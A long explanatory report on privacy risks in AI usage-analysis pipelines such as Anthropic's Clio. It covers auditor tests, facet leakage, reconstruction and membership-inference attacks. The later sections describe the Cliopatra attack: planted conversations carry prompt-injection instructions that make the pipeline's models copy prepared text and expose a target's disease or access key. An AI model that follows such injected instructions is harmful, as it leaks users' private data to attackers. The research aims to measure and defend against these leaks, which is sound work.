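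To test the auditor, Tamkin and colleagues took 607 real cluster descriptions that they considered safe and created 630 unsafe ones by inserting fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 descriptions correctly and made about 25 mistakes. Missed leaks and false alarms count equally in the 98% figure. If all 25 were missed leaks, the auditor would have let through about 4% of the unsafe descriptions.

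Someone had planted each of those details to be found, often in a form that a careful reader would notice. Leaks can be subtler, and the auditor later performed very badly against deliberate attacks. In the 2026 pilot, the staff who checked the open-ended clusters altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Those figures include clusters that explained how to get around Claude's safeguards, so they don't measure how often the auditor missed private information.

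### Anthropic's measurements in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 Claude conversations at three points in the pipeline. About 10% of the raw conversations, or roughly 500, scored 1 or 2. Summarising cut this by about 85%, to about 1.5% of conversations, or roughly 75. The auditor scored almost all the cluster summaries 5 and a few 4, with none at 3 or below.

The auditor was both the last safeguard and the measuring instrument, so if it wrongly classified a type of detail as harmless, that detail would be missing from all three measurements. Independent human raters could have caught such an error.

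A sample of 5,000 conversations also produces few clusters, about 50 if they averaged 100 conversations each, as in the cost estimate. Finding no failures among 50 clusters is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, because at that rate a test would still find none about one time in twenty. The result is therefore good evidence against frequent leaks in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that a run with thousands of clusters would have no leaks, since even a rare failure would probably occur somewhere in it.

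The researchers also tested whether the aggregate patterns survive. They generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, spread across 20 known topics, and had Clio summarise and cluster them. Clio then matched each cluster to one of the known topics, which put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to the model's tendency to avoid such material, which affected both the test chats and the summaries. Some categories also overlapped. A chat that promotes a fake cure, for example, could belong under either conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

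### How much survives in a medical facet

Two years later, a different test of facet extraction produced much higher numbers. For *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio from the published prompts. The paper is mostly about an attack on the system, but they first measured what the facets contained without the attack.

The researchers created 100 fictional patients, each with an age, a gender, symptoms and one of 47 diseases, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a realistic chat for each. In one, a user describes a 47-year-old father with a history of lung cancer who is having difficulty breathing. They then used small models from four families to extract a facet from every chat, and counted how often each type of information remained in the facets.

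| Model that wrote the facets | Disease | Gender | Symptoms | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (3 Haiku) | 49% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemma (4B) | 39% | 53% | 42% | 2% |
| LLaMA (8B) | 51% | 57% | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen (4B) | 73% | 63% | 92% | 44% |

Annamalai and colleagues used the same Claude model that Anthropic had used in 2024 and gave it essentially the same instructions. The models filtered out different details. Gemma removed almost every age but kept more of the symptoms than Claude did.

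Part of the gap between 49% and Anthropic's 1.5% comes from the conversations themselves. Anthropic sampled ordinary use, and the auditor found nothing private in about 90% of the conversations, whereas every medical chat mentioned a disease. A fairer comparison would count only the Anthropic conversations that were private before summarising. If the 1.5% all came from that original 10%, then about 15% of the private conversations still contained private information after summarising.

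The rest of the difference probably has a lot to do with what each team counted. Suppose a facet says that the user wants help with the breathing difficulties of a 47-year-old man who has had lung cancer. Annamalai and colleagues would correctly record that the disease, age, gender and symptoms all remained. Anthropic's auditor would probably give the same facet a 4 or a 5, also correctly, because it could describe many men.

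Annamalai and colleagues defend their broader definition by arguing that Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as protecting privacy in general, and that the words "and so on" after the list of forbidden details show that the list was only a set of examples. The example about suicidal thoughts suggests a narrower definition, since it shows that Anthropic accepted sensitive health information as long as it didn't identify anyone. Which definition is more useful depends on who is reading. A stranger who reads about a 47-year-old man with lung cancer learns nothing about anyone in particular, but his employer, who already knows his age and has noticed his breathlessness, might recognise him and learn the diagnosis.

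But the employer would not normally see the facet, because facets stay inside the operator's systems. Outsiders get only the cluster descriptions, where one patient's disease would ordinarily disappear among the others. The 49% is the share of chats in which a later stage could still leak the disease.

An exact string can survive too. Annamalai and colleagues wrote 100 chats in which a user asks for help building an app and supplies an access key, a random string of 24 characters that works like a password. The key survived in 56 of the 100 facets. The user had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which made it part of the request. The extractor probably treats a sum of money similarly. If the baker mentions the $312,400 in passing, it is likely to disappear, but it has a better chance of surviving if the question is whether someone who owes $312,400 qualifies for a particular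 type of bankruptcy.

### What happens when summaries quote users

Clio's model writes each description in its own words. A simpler pipeline could illustrate each cluster with a few typical messages, which would be more vivid but much less safe. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the difference in safety by planting marker strings, called canaries, in made-up conversations. The canaries were invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and short unique phrases. If a canary appears word for word in a summary, it has definitely leaked, and nobody has to judge whether the text is private.

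Mehta generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, giving each conversation a 60% chance of containing markers, and sorted them into 54 clusters. Markers appeared in 52 of the clusters. When the summaries quoted example conversations, the summaries of 50 of those 52 clusters leaked at least one marker.

Only 51 of the 1,835 marker instances (2.8%) leaked, because each summary quoted so little of its cluster. A typical user would have been quite safe, but nearly every published summary exposed somebody. An operator that looked only at the 2.8% rate could easily conclude that its summaries were harmless.

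Mehta then added a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and redaction software that deleted anything resembling an email address, phone number, US postal code or marker. These defences reduced measured leakage to zero, but they also reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32.

The experiment did not test the defences separately, but the counts suggest that redaction provided most of the protection. The 32 clusters that met the minimum still contained 1,699 of the 1,835 marker instances (93%), and the summaries could have quoted any of them. The redaction rules also included the patterns that Mehta had used to create the markers, which is an unrealistic advantage because an operator doesn't know in advance what its users' secrets look like. The minimum was less strict than Clio's because it counted only conversations, so one person could have filled a cluster.

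A test that searches for marker strings cannot detect paraphrased leaks. If a summary turned "$312,400" into "a little over $300,000", the test would record no leak, though the partner would learn nearly as much. It would also miss "the only baker in town with a silent partner", which identifies a person in ordinary words. Mehta acknowledges that redaction rules miss these too. The 50 leaking clusters also don't show how often Clio leaks, because Clio does not quote its users.

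### Sorting messages into fixed categories

An operator can avoid free text in its results by writing a list of categories in advance and having a model choose one for each message. Chatterji and colleagues used this method for OpenAI's study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. As Annamalai and colleagues describe the pipeline, software first removes personal details, and then five classifiers assign labels from fixed lists of up to 333 entries. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

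*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which applies similar classifiers to WildChat, includes the instructions for one of them. The model must read a message in context and answer only with a 1 if the message is likely to be part of the user's work, or a 0 if not. "Rewrite this HR complaint" gets a 1, and "does ice reduce pimples?" gets a 0. The baker's message would probably get a 1. That output would contain nothing about the bakery, the bankruptcy or the partner, and the published result would be a percentage.

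A topic label contains a little more. OpenAI's list has 24 topics, so a label can carry at most about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24). It usually carries less, because some topics are much more common than others. According to Chatterji and colleagues, three broad groups account for nearly 80% of all conversations. One of them, "Seeking Information", covers requests as different as interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. A facet of 200 letters, by contrast, can hold about 200 bits by the earlier estimate of one bit per letter, far more than the 13.3 needed to specify the baker's debt.

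What the bits can describe matters even more than how many there are. The operator writes its list before it reads any messages, and no list has an entry for "$312,400". A classifier's mistake gives the baker the wrong label, whereas a mistake by Clio's extractor can put the baker's own words in a facet. Counting then removes the link between the label and the person. If 40,000 messages in a sample concern legal questions, deleting the baker's message changes the total to 39,999, and a reader who sees only one total cannot tell whether it includes the baker's message.

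Fixed categories are not completely safe. Five labels, each from a list of 333, could in theory carry about 42 bits of information, and 33 bits are enough to give every person on Earth a different code. Most of the lists are probably shorter, and OpenAI publishes totals, not each user's combination of labels. But Annamalai and colleagues warn that an unusual conversation could stand out by its labels, especially in a detailed table.

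The operator can also no longer discover uses that it did not expect. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Its researchers worked only from category labels and never saw the requests. They acknowledge that a predefined list limits how well they can classify new behaviour or behaviour that crosses categories. Clio found the network of search-engine spammers without anyone first creating a category for them.

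Operators can use both methods. Anthropic's current system groups answers to open questions and tallies answers to multiple-choice ones. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft's analysis of health questions to its assistant Copilot relied on written summaries and clusters much like Clio's. Microsoft's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) instead sorted conversations into fixed domains.

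The second Microsoft study also shows that a pipeline can end in fixed categories and still produce revealing text along the way. Before classifying anything, a model read all of a user's conversations together and wrote a short profile of that person, which for students included their field of study. The researchers had already removed identifying details from the data. Even so, a profile of the baker might combine details from conversations weeks apart, such as the trade, the debts and the trouble with the partner, though none of these would appear in the published percentages.

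OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* had no such profiles, and its classifiers ran without human review. But the researchers used a user identifier to match the classifiers' results with survey answers so they could compare them. Within the company, each label therefore stayed attached to a particular account until the researchers combined the results.

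## What can be deduced from published tables and cluster lists

An outsider sees only the totals, percentages and cluster descriptions that an operator publishes, but can still deduce individual records from the totals. The simplest attacks require only subtraction, while the most powerful require thousands of accurate numbers about the same people.

### Subtraction, overlap and crossing

Operators usually withhold any number that covers too few people, but a reader can sometimes work it out from the other published numbers. In an example from Anthropic, a researcher asks how frustrated the user was in each of 100 conversations, and the published results are 70% "low" and 29% "medium". The one remaining conversation must have been "high", even though Anthropic suppressed that category.

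If a table has both row and column totals, a reader has two ways to find a missing number. Suppose an operator publishes this table of 100 conversations, each with a different owner of a food business in one county who asked about money. The operator withholds any count below three.

| | Loans | Tax | Bankruptcy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés | 24 | 21 | 5 | 50 |
| Restaurants | 18 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
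| Bakeries | 5 | 4 | withheld | 10 |
| Total | 47 | 41 | 12 | 100 |

A reader can recover the hidden number by subtraction, using either the bakeries' row (10 − 5 − 4 = 1) or the bankruptcy column (12 − 5 − 6 = 1). To hide it, the operator has to withhold other cells too, which statisticians call complementary suppression. If the operator also removed three harmless numbers, the bakeries' tax figure and the cafés' figures for tax and bankruptcy, a reader could work out only that between zero and five bakery owners had asked about bankruptcy.

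Subtraction also works across two publications that cover overlapping groups. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

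A deletion can expose someone in the same way. Suppose an operator studies how much users owe and publishes an average of $180,000 for 20 bakery owners. The baker then deletes the conversation, and the operator updates the table to 19 owners with an average of $173,032. A partner who knows about the deletion can calculate 20 × $180,000 − 19 × $173,032 = $312,392, which is within $8 of the true debt, without knowing what anyone else owed. If the operator had drawn a new random sample for the update, the two averages would describe mostly different people, and the same calculation would not reveal the baker's debt.

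Crossing several facets can reduce a group to one person without anyone subtracting one published count from another. Suppose a model records each user's trade, topic, type of town and age band in a study of 250,000 conversations. If 1 user in 500 owns a bakery, there are 500 conversations with bakery owners. If 2% of those concern bankruptcy, 10 remain. If a fifth of the 10 come from small towns, 2 remain, and if a tenth of users are aged 45 to 49, the expected number falls to 0.2. The operator could publish a separate tally for each facet without exposing a baker who fits all four descriptions, because each group would contain hundreds of people or more. But in a table that crossed all four facets, a conversation in that baker's cell would probably be the only one there.

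Each added question multiplies the number of cells in a table. For 250,000 conversations, four questions with ten possible answers each produce 10,000 combinations, with an average of 25 conversations per combination. Six such questions produce a million combinations, four times the number of conversations. Anthropic therefore applies its minimum size to the intersections of clusters as well as to the clusters themselves.

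A minimum group size doesn't help when everyone in the group gives the same answer, and a larger group just exposes more people. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which line managers see only the totals for their teams. If a manager knows that the whole team took part and sees that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of it.

### Rebuilding a database from its counts

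With enough overlapping counts, an attacker can solve for everybody at once. Suppose a baker, a café owner, a butcher and a florist have each either filed for bankruptcy or not, and someone publishes the number of filings in every group of three:

| Group | Filings |
|---|---|
| Baker, café owner, butcher | 2 |
| Baker, café owner, florist | 2 |
| Baker, butcher, florist | 1 |
| Café owner, butcher, florist | 1 |

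No single count shows whether a particular owner filed. But the counts add up to 6, and each owner appears in three groups, so there were two filings. The group without the baker had only one filing, so the baker must have filed. The same reasoning shows that the café owner filed and the other two did not.

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that an attacker can recover individual secrets from published counts even if every count is slightly wrong. Their database holds a secret yes or no for each of n people. The attacker receives counts of the yeses in many different groups, each within E of the true count, and looks for any list of answers that would produce counts within E of the published ones.

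Suppose an attacker has a count of "yes" answers for every possible group of people, each accurate to within E. Any list of individual answers that matches all these counts to within E must be almost right. Take the group of people whom the list marks "yes" but whose true answer is "no". Their true count is zero, so the published count is at most E. The list's count equals the size of the group and must be within E of the published count, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to people with the opposite error, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and counts accurate to within 10, at least 960 of the answers would be right.

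Counting every possible group is impractical, because 1,000 people can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient attack that uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method. For n people, it needs on the order of n(log n)² counts of randomly chosen groups, and it recovers nearly the whole list if the errors are much smaller than √n. For 250,000 people, √n is 500, so rounding every count to the nearest ten would not prevent the attack.

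The attacker must also know who belongs to each group. A reader who sees that 1,250 conversations in a sample were about bankruptcy can't use that count to work out who discussed bankruptcy without knowing whose conversations were in the sample.

### How much of the census attack was chance

The best-known reconstruction of real data used the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau had published tables for every census block, the smallest area it reports on, broken down by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its researchers searched for individual records that would add up to the published tables. They then matched these records by location, age and sex to a file with names, which let them attach a race and ethnicity to named people. According to *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022), the researchers claimed that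 an attacker with an accurate file of names could re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

Muralidhar objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. For example, if a block has two men and two women, and two of the four residents are 47 and two are 60, there could be zero, one or two men aged 47. A table of age by sex would give the exact number, so the strength of the objection depends on how detailed the published tables are.

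*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes how two other critics, Ruggles and Van Riper, tested how well random guessing would do. They built 10,000 artificial blocks from national statistics on age, sex and block size. They also used the fact that, on average, 78% of people belong to the majority race and ethnicity of their block. Then they "reconstructed" the blocks by randomly assigning ages and sexes a second time. On average, 41% of the random records matched on block, age, sex, race and ethnicity, compared with 45% for the Census Bureau's attack.

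*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) disputes the comparison and puts the Bureau's rate at 46.48%. It argues that another of Ruggles and Van Riper's figures, 57%, is really the probability that a random block contains a 50-year-old woman. Fewer than 1% of Americans are 50-year-old women, but many blocks have at least one, and finding one does not reveal who she is. It also rejects Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's argument that properly protected tables withhold the cells an attacker would need, on the grounds that the 2010 tables withheld none of those cells.

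The reply is right that a chance match identifies nobody, but a match in the Bureau's attack could also be due to chance. The overall match rate is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the accuracy of a good baseline guess for the same people. Even then, an average could hide the people most at risk. An attacker who always guesses the majority race will be right about most residents of a block, but wrong about the only Asian resident of an otherwise white block. If the tables reveal that resident's race, the attacker learns something that guessing would have missed, even if the average rises by only a few points.

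### Detecting that someone was in the data

An attacker may only need to infer that a person's record is in a data set to learn something about that person. The EDPB gives the example of a supposedly anonymous data set about members of a rowing club. Anyone who can infer that Alex's record is in it learns that Alex belongs to the club. If the data come from patients with a particular disease, they learn that Alex has the disease.

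Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that averages can reveal inclusion in a genetic study. They worked with places in the genome, called markers, where people carry one of two common variants. Let Yⱼ be the share of a person's copies of marker j that are of one variant, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let Mⱼ be the average share in the mixture or study, and Popⱼ the average in a reference population with similar ancestry. For each marker, the attacker calculates

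Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|.

A positive value means that the person is closer to the study's average than to the reference population's. These values should average about zero for someone who is not in the study, but they tend to be positive for a participant, whose DNA has shifted every study average slightly towards their own. The attacker divides the mean of D over all s markers by its standard error, SD(D)/√s, to test whether the mean is larger than chance would produce.

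One person shifts a study's average at each genetic marker only slightly. In a study of 1,000 people, someone with two copies of a variant whose frequency in the population is 50% would move the average from 0.5 to 0.5005. Random differences between groups of that size are about 22 times as large. But the shifts add up over many markers while the random differences partly cancel, so with 50,000 independent markers of this kind, the total would be about ten standard deviations from zero.

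Homer and colleagues tested the method on real DNA. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone present, with no false positives, even when each person contributed as little as 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. Their simulations suggest that 10,000 to 50,000 markers are enough. To use the published averages, an attacker also needs the target's genotype at those markers, or in some cases a parent's, and a reference population whose ancestry matches the study's.

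### Anthropic's 2026 release and its threat model

In August 2026, Anthropic published the cluster data from the three outside studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR, which used samples from that April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude conversations, including requests for legal and financial guidance like the baker's. METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wanted to give outsiders data on real usage that only a few AI companies hold.

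The accompanying threat model lists four harms. Identity linkage and attribute disclosure concern one person, and small-group disclosure concerns the members of a small, recognisable group. Organisational disclosure connects a recognisable organisation to something it has not made public, such as a planned product. Anthropic includes this harm for reasons of commercial confidentiality.

Anthropic excludes general findings about anonymous users, even unflattering ones. It also does not count the recovery of a suppressed number, such as the one "high" conversation in 100, unless it leads to one of the four harms. This is reasonable for a sample drawn from around the world, where "one conversation was highly frustrated" could refer to anyone, but it would be less reasonable for a table about ten bakers in one county.

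Anthropic also assesses each release against the three criteria in the EDPB's draft. "No record isolation" requires that no combination of attributes in the data be unique to one person. "No linkage" requires that nobody be able to match the data to information held elsewhere about the same person. "No inference" requires that the data support no "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, depends on the published data, and could not come from general knowledge or data about the general population.

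One of the EDPB's tests is to produce the data again without the person's record and see whether the inference still works. Computer scientists apply a similar test to the smoker who stayed out of the study, with the same result. If a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and applies this to a new customer, the records can still pass the test. The test works less well for a unanimous group. The manager would still have a strong guess about one member's view without that member's survey answer, but the EDPB treats the unanimous result as information about each member.

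Under the draft, a data set counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a low average leak rate is not enough. However, an inference counts only if the attacker can tell that it is right. If someone infers the salaries of a company's entire staff and is correct about one person, without knowing which, the inference does not count. The publisher of a data set that fails one of the criteria must examine whether anyone could single people out, since the failure does not automatically make the data personal. The rules may still change, since the EDPB was taking comments on the draft until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

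Anthropic's model of the attacker draws on the "motivated intruder" test from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and uses the internet, libraries and public documents. Anthropic's intruder is stronger in some ways, with access to the most capable AI models and knowledge of the study's questions, its sample size and how the clustering works.

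Anthropic's intruder is weaker in another way, because it can use only publicly available information. The ICO's intruder may question people who know the target, or advertise for them to come forward, and the ICO names estranged partners among the possible intruders. It also tells publishers to consider what family, friends and colleagues know. So what the baker's business partner knows counts in the ICO's test but not in Anthropic's.

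The EDPB allows a publisher to disregard people who know the targets personally if those acquaintances are very unlikely to see the data. In its example, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses behind strong security. That reasoning doesn't extend to a public download, which a target's partner can open as easily as anyone else.

### Which attacks carry over

Subtracting one study from another is unlikely to work on the August release, because each study drew its own random sample. If there were 50 million eligible conversations, the baker's conversation would have a 1 in 200 chance of being in any one sample of 250,000, and a 1 in 40,000 chance of being in two given samples. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time.

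Sampling also leaves the neighbour unsure whether the baker is in the data, which weakens any attack that relies on knowing who is in it. In a footnote written before the release, the privacy consultant Ted suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy, partly because of this sampling and partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Since August, only the sampling argument has applied to the published studies.

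Reconstruction faces two obstacles. A count between 0 and 250,000 can carry at most about 18 bits, so recovering 250,000 independent yes-or-no secrets would take at least about 14,000 counts, even if each were exact and none repeated information from another. The attacker would also have to know which people each count covered. Census tables tie their counts to blocks with known addresses, but outsiders cannot list the members of a cluster about bankruptcy, and the cluster's boundaries change from run to run.

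Homer and colleagues' method does poorly for a related reason. A genome affects tens of thousands of published averages, whereas a conversation affects only one count per question. Suppose a study asks 20 independent questions, and about 1,000 conversations share the baker's answer to each. The baker's conversation would raise each count by 1, while random sampling would typically move it by about 32. Over all 20 questions, the baker's conversation would shift the combined result by about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with ten in the genetic example. An attacker could not distinguish that shift from chance, even knowing exactly how the baker's conversation would be classified.

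These calculations don't cover cluster descriptions, which are text rather than numbers. If a description revealed the baker's debt, the attacker would not need thousands of counts to learn about it. Random sampling would not protect the baker either, because the description would prove that the conversation was in the sample.

Regional tables are riskier than worldwide ones. Anthropic's public files for the Anthropic Economic Index, its continuing study of how people use Claude, break usage down by country and US state. Suppose the row for a country of 80,000 people covered 60 sampled conversations, of which 35 were for work, 24 were personal, and one was neither. Nobody could tell from this who held that one conversation, but there would be far fewer candidates than in a worldwide sample. If the table also gave topics or occupations, combining them could narrow the candidates much further.

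Repeated releases add to the risk even if each one uses a fresh sample. A reader could notice that a topic had appeared in a small region just after a local firm began laying people off, even though subtracting one month's count from the next would not isolate a person. The ICO describes a public authority that released statistics about a programme's participants each year for three years, then withheld them in the fourth. By then, the programme had fewer participants, a prominent event had given people a reason to look for them, and the press had published more about them. The earlier releases had been safe when the authority made them, but these changes raised the risk, so a publisher has to repeat the assessment before each release.

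### What the Imperial audit can show

Before publishing, Anthropic gave the clusters and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in this kind of attack. The lab's researchers have studied membership inference against language models and synthetic data, and have used automated search to find weaknesses in systems that answer statistical queries. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and Anthropic offered more if they needed it.

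The lab's researchers did not re-identify any user or find a violation of the threat model. They recognised an open-source project from one cluster's wording, but Anthropic did not count this as a violation. Anthropic plans to run the lab's linking method on future releases itself, in addition to the larger minimums and the changes to how the model writes descriptions.

All of this comes from Anthropic, and the lab does not appear to have published its own account, so it is unclear which attacks the researchers tried, how much of the money they spent, or how close they came to succeeding. Anthropic also revised the threat model after the researchers received it, so the published version is not exactly the one they tested.

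A failed attack by specialists is evidence that a release is safe, and this evidence is stronger the more likely they were to find a leak if there was one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the release has a serious leak, and that the specialists would have a 50% chance of finding such a leak in two weeks. After the attack fails, the observer should lower the estimate to about 11%. If the specialists would have a 90% chance of finding the leak, the estimate should fall to about 2%. Nobody has published that detection rate.

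The researchers also had no list of people known to be in the data. They had to find an identifiable person among roughly 750,000 conversations without knowing whether there was one, and they could not check their guesses against the conversations. An operator could learn more by recruiting volunteers, including their conversations in a sample, and telling the attackers who the volunteers were. If the attackers failed to recover a secret about any of 60 volunteers, the success rate for people like the volunteers would probably be below 5%. This test would still not cover people whose circumstances were more unusual than the volunteers', or whose business partners knew more than the attackers did.

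The audit's result applies to attackers who only read what Anthropic publishes. In its threat model, Anthropic considers people who plant their own conversations to influence the clusters, but dismisses the method as impractical. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not rule out their attack, which relies on planted conversations, and that audits reveal most when they assume an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

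## Planting conversations to expose someone else's

Anyone with an account can plant conversations with the assistant, and some of them may end up in the operator's next analysis. In March 2026, Annamalai and colleagues presented Cliopatra, an attack on Clio that uses planted conversations to expose a particular person's secret. The attack exploits Clio's minimum cluster size, which Anthropic describes as a guard against identifying how any individual uses Claude.

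### Filling a group with fake members

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a referendum. A thousand people vote yes or no, almost all of them no, and the organiser announces the number of yes votes only if it is above 100. An observer who knows how 100 other people voted learns nothing about a target, because the total stays far below the threshold. An attacker who casts 100 fake yes votes can learn much more. If the target votes yes, the total reaches 101 and the organiser announces it, whereas if the target votes no, the organiser probably announces nothing.

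Online advertising had the same weakness. In *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, Korolova (2011) worked out the age of a friend who had hidden it on Facebook. The friend was the only person at her workplace who had gone to a certain college, so Korolova bought identical ads aimed at women with that employer and college, one for each age from 33 to 37. Facebook showed only the ad for 35-year-olds, her correct age, and the experiment cost a few cents.

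Korolova reported the problem, and Facebook began suggesting a broader audience to advertisers whose ads would reach no more than about 20 people. She pointed out that an attacker could get around this by creating more than 20 fake accounts with the target's known attributes and disregarding the ads shown to those accounts. She did not test this. Seven years later, Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) showed that advertisers could still reach a single chosen person and violate people's privacy through Facebook's system.

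An attacker can also use fake profiles to learn a person's interests from a recommendation system. If the profiles share the target's known interests, the system may recommend other things the target likes. *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* found that this attack worked on real data, although some users may be safe because they closely resemble other real users.

Ted, in *Research highlight*, calls Cliopatra "a new and clever take on an old attack", since researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against attackers who can add records. Cliopatra is new in that its fake records contain instructions for the language models in the pipeline. Ted faults Anthropic's 2024 paper for overlooking planted data.

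### How the planted conversations work

Suppose the baker's partner wants to know what the baker has told the assistant, and Clio drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. The partner opens several accounts and plants 49 conversations, each resembling what a 47-year-old bakery owner with money problems might write. Each also contains hidden instructions for the models that will analyse it later. This technique, called prompt injection, works when a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process.

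The extractor normally rewords each conversation as a facet. The planted conversations contain hidden instructions to copy a prepared sentence instead, so their facets are almost identical and carry a second instruction to the next model. Because the sentence resembles the baker's likely request, the embedding model should place the planted facets close to the baker's. If no other cluster is a better match, the baker's facet joins their cluster.

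The size check then helps the partner. Clio would drop the cluster at 49 conversations, but the baker's conversation brings it to 50, so it goes on to the model that writes the description. The random draw of 50 facets doesn't protect the baker in a cluster this small, because it includes every facet. The second hidden instruction tells the model to include the private detail it finds there, although the model's own prompt asks for what most of the facets have in common.

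If the description passes the auditor, the partner only has to find it among the published clusters. A word search for the known details may be enough, or the partner can give all the descriptions to a language model and ask which one fits the baker. But if the extractor left the $312,400 out of the facet, no instruction to a later model can recover it.

The partner also needs to know the unpublished minimum cluster size. Annamalai and colleagues infer that it is about 50, because the model reads 50 facets and the smallest cluster visible in the published interface has 51 conversations. An attacker who overestimated the minimum would plant too many conversations, and the cluster would appear even without the target. Its appearance then wouldn't show whether the target's conversation was in it, but the description might still contain the secret.

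### What the experiment measured

The researchers used their local copy of Clio and the 100 fictional patients described earlier, and did not attack Anthropic's live system or any real user. In each run, they added one patient's chat and 49 planted chats to 1,000 random chats from WildChat, and set the number of clusters so that the average cluster held 50 chats. They repeated this with Claude, Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA models. They also released their code and printed the planted texts in full, so another attacker could build on their work.

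In the main test, the attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of the 47 possible diseases. As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed from the same information without any cluster descriptions and named the right disease for 22% of patients. With the descriptions from the Claude version of the pipeline, the attacker was right for 39%.

The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker fell back on the baseline guess whenever the descriptions revealed nothing useful. In the revised paper, the researchers also tested an attacker who could abstain. With Claude models, this attacker abstained for 83% of patients and was right about all of the other 17%. Guessing for the 83% with 22% accuracy would add about 18 percentage points, so luck accounts for roughly half of the overall success rate. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" is the share of diseases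 that an attacker who could abstain extracted from the Qwen version.

The overall rate also depends on how well the attacker guesses. When the researchers added one example patient per disease to the guessing model's prompt, the baseline rose from 22% to 36%. The success rate of a simple word search on the Claude version rose from 34% to 44%, so its advantage over guessing shrank from 12 percentage points to 8. The number of confident answers does not depend on the guessing model in this way, so it better measures what the pipeline leaked. It also matters more to a victim, because a partner who can recognise a successful extraction learns the secret, even if only 17% of attempts succeed. A partner who is right 39% of the time but cannot tell when still has only a suspicion.

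The researchers then generated new patients, told the attacker five symptoms instead of one, and varied the number of WildChat chats. Five symptoms reveal a lot about a disease, so the baseline rose to 50%. The table gives the results for Claude models.

| WildChat chats in the run | Attacker abstained | Diseases extracted with confidence | Right answers overall, including guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
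| 1,000 | 74% | 26% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 8% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 2% | 52% |

In the attack on 100,000 chats, the descriptions revealed the disease of only two of 100 patients. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The last column makes the attack look far more successful than it was, since an attacker with no access to Clio's output would have scored 50%.

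The attack weakens as the dataset grows because other people's medical questions are more likely to match a patient's facet more closely than the planted chats do. To keep the average cluster at 50 chats, the researchers needed about 20 clusters for 1,000 chats and about 2,000 for 100,000. An attacker with more side information could imitate the target's conversation more closely, which might restore some of the attack's effectiveness.

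In the runs with five symptoms and 1,000 chats, all 163 of the attacker's confident answers across the four model families were right, which makes an error rate much above 2% unlikely under those conditions. But each run contained only one planted patient, and 1,000 random chats would rarely include another person of the same age and gender with the same symptoms. A sample of 250,000 real conversations might include several. If a stranger's conversation took the fiftieth place in the cluster, the attacker could confidently attribute the stranger's disease to the target.

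The attack can also recover exact strings, as the researchers' chats with access keys show. The attacker, who knew the company's name and what kind of app the user was building, extracted all 56 keys that remained in the facets. The chance of guessing one such key is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁷, so luck cannot explain any of these successes. The baker's debt would be at similar risk if the extractor kept it in the facet.

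### Why the auditor passed the leaks

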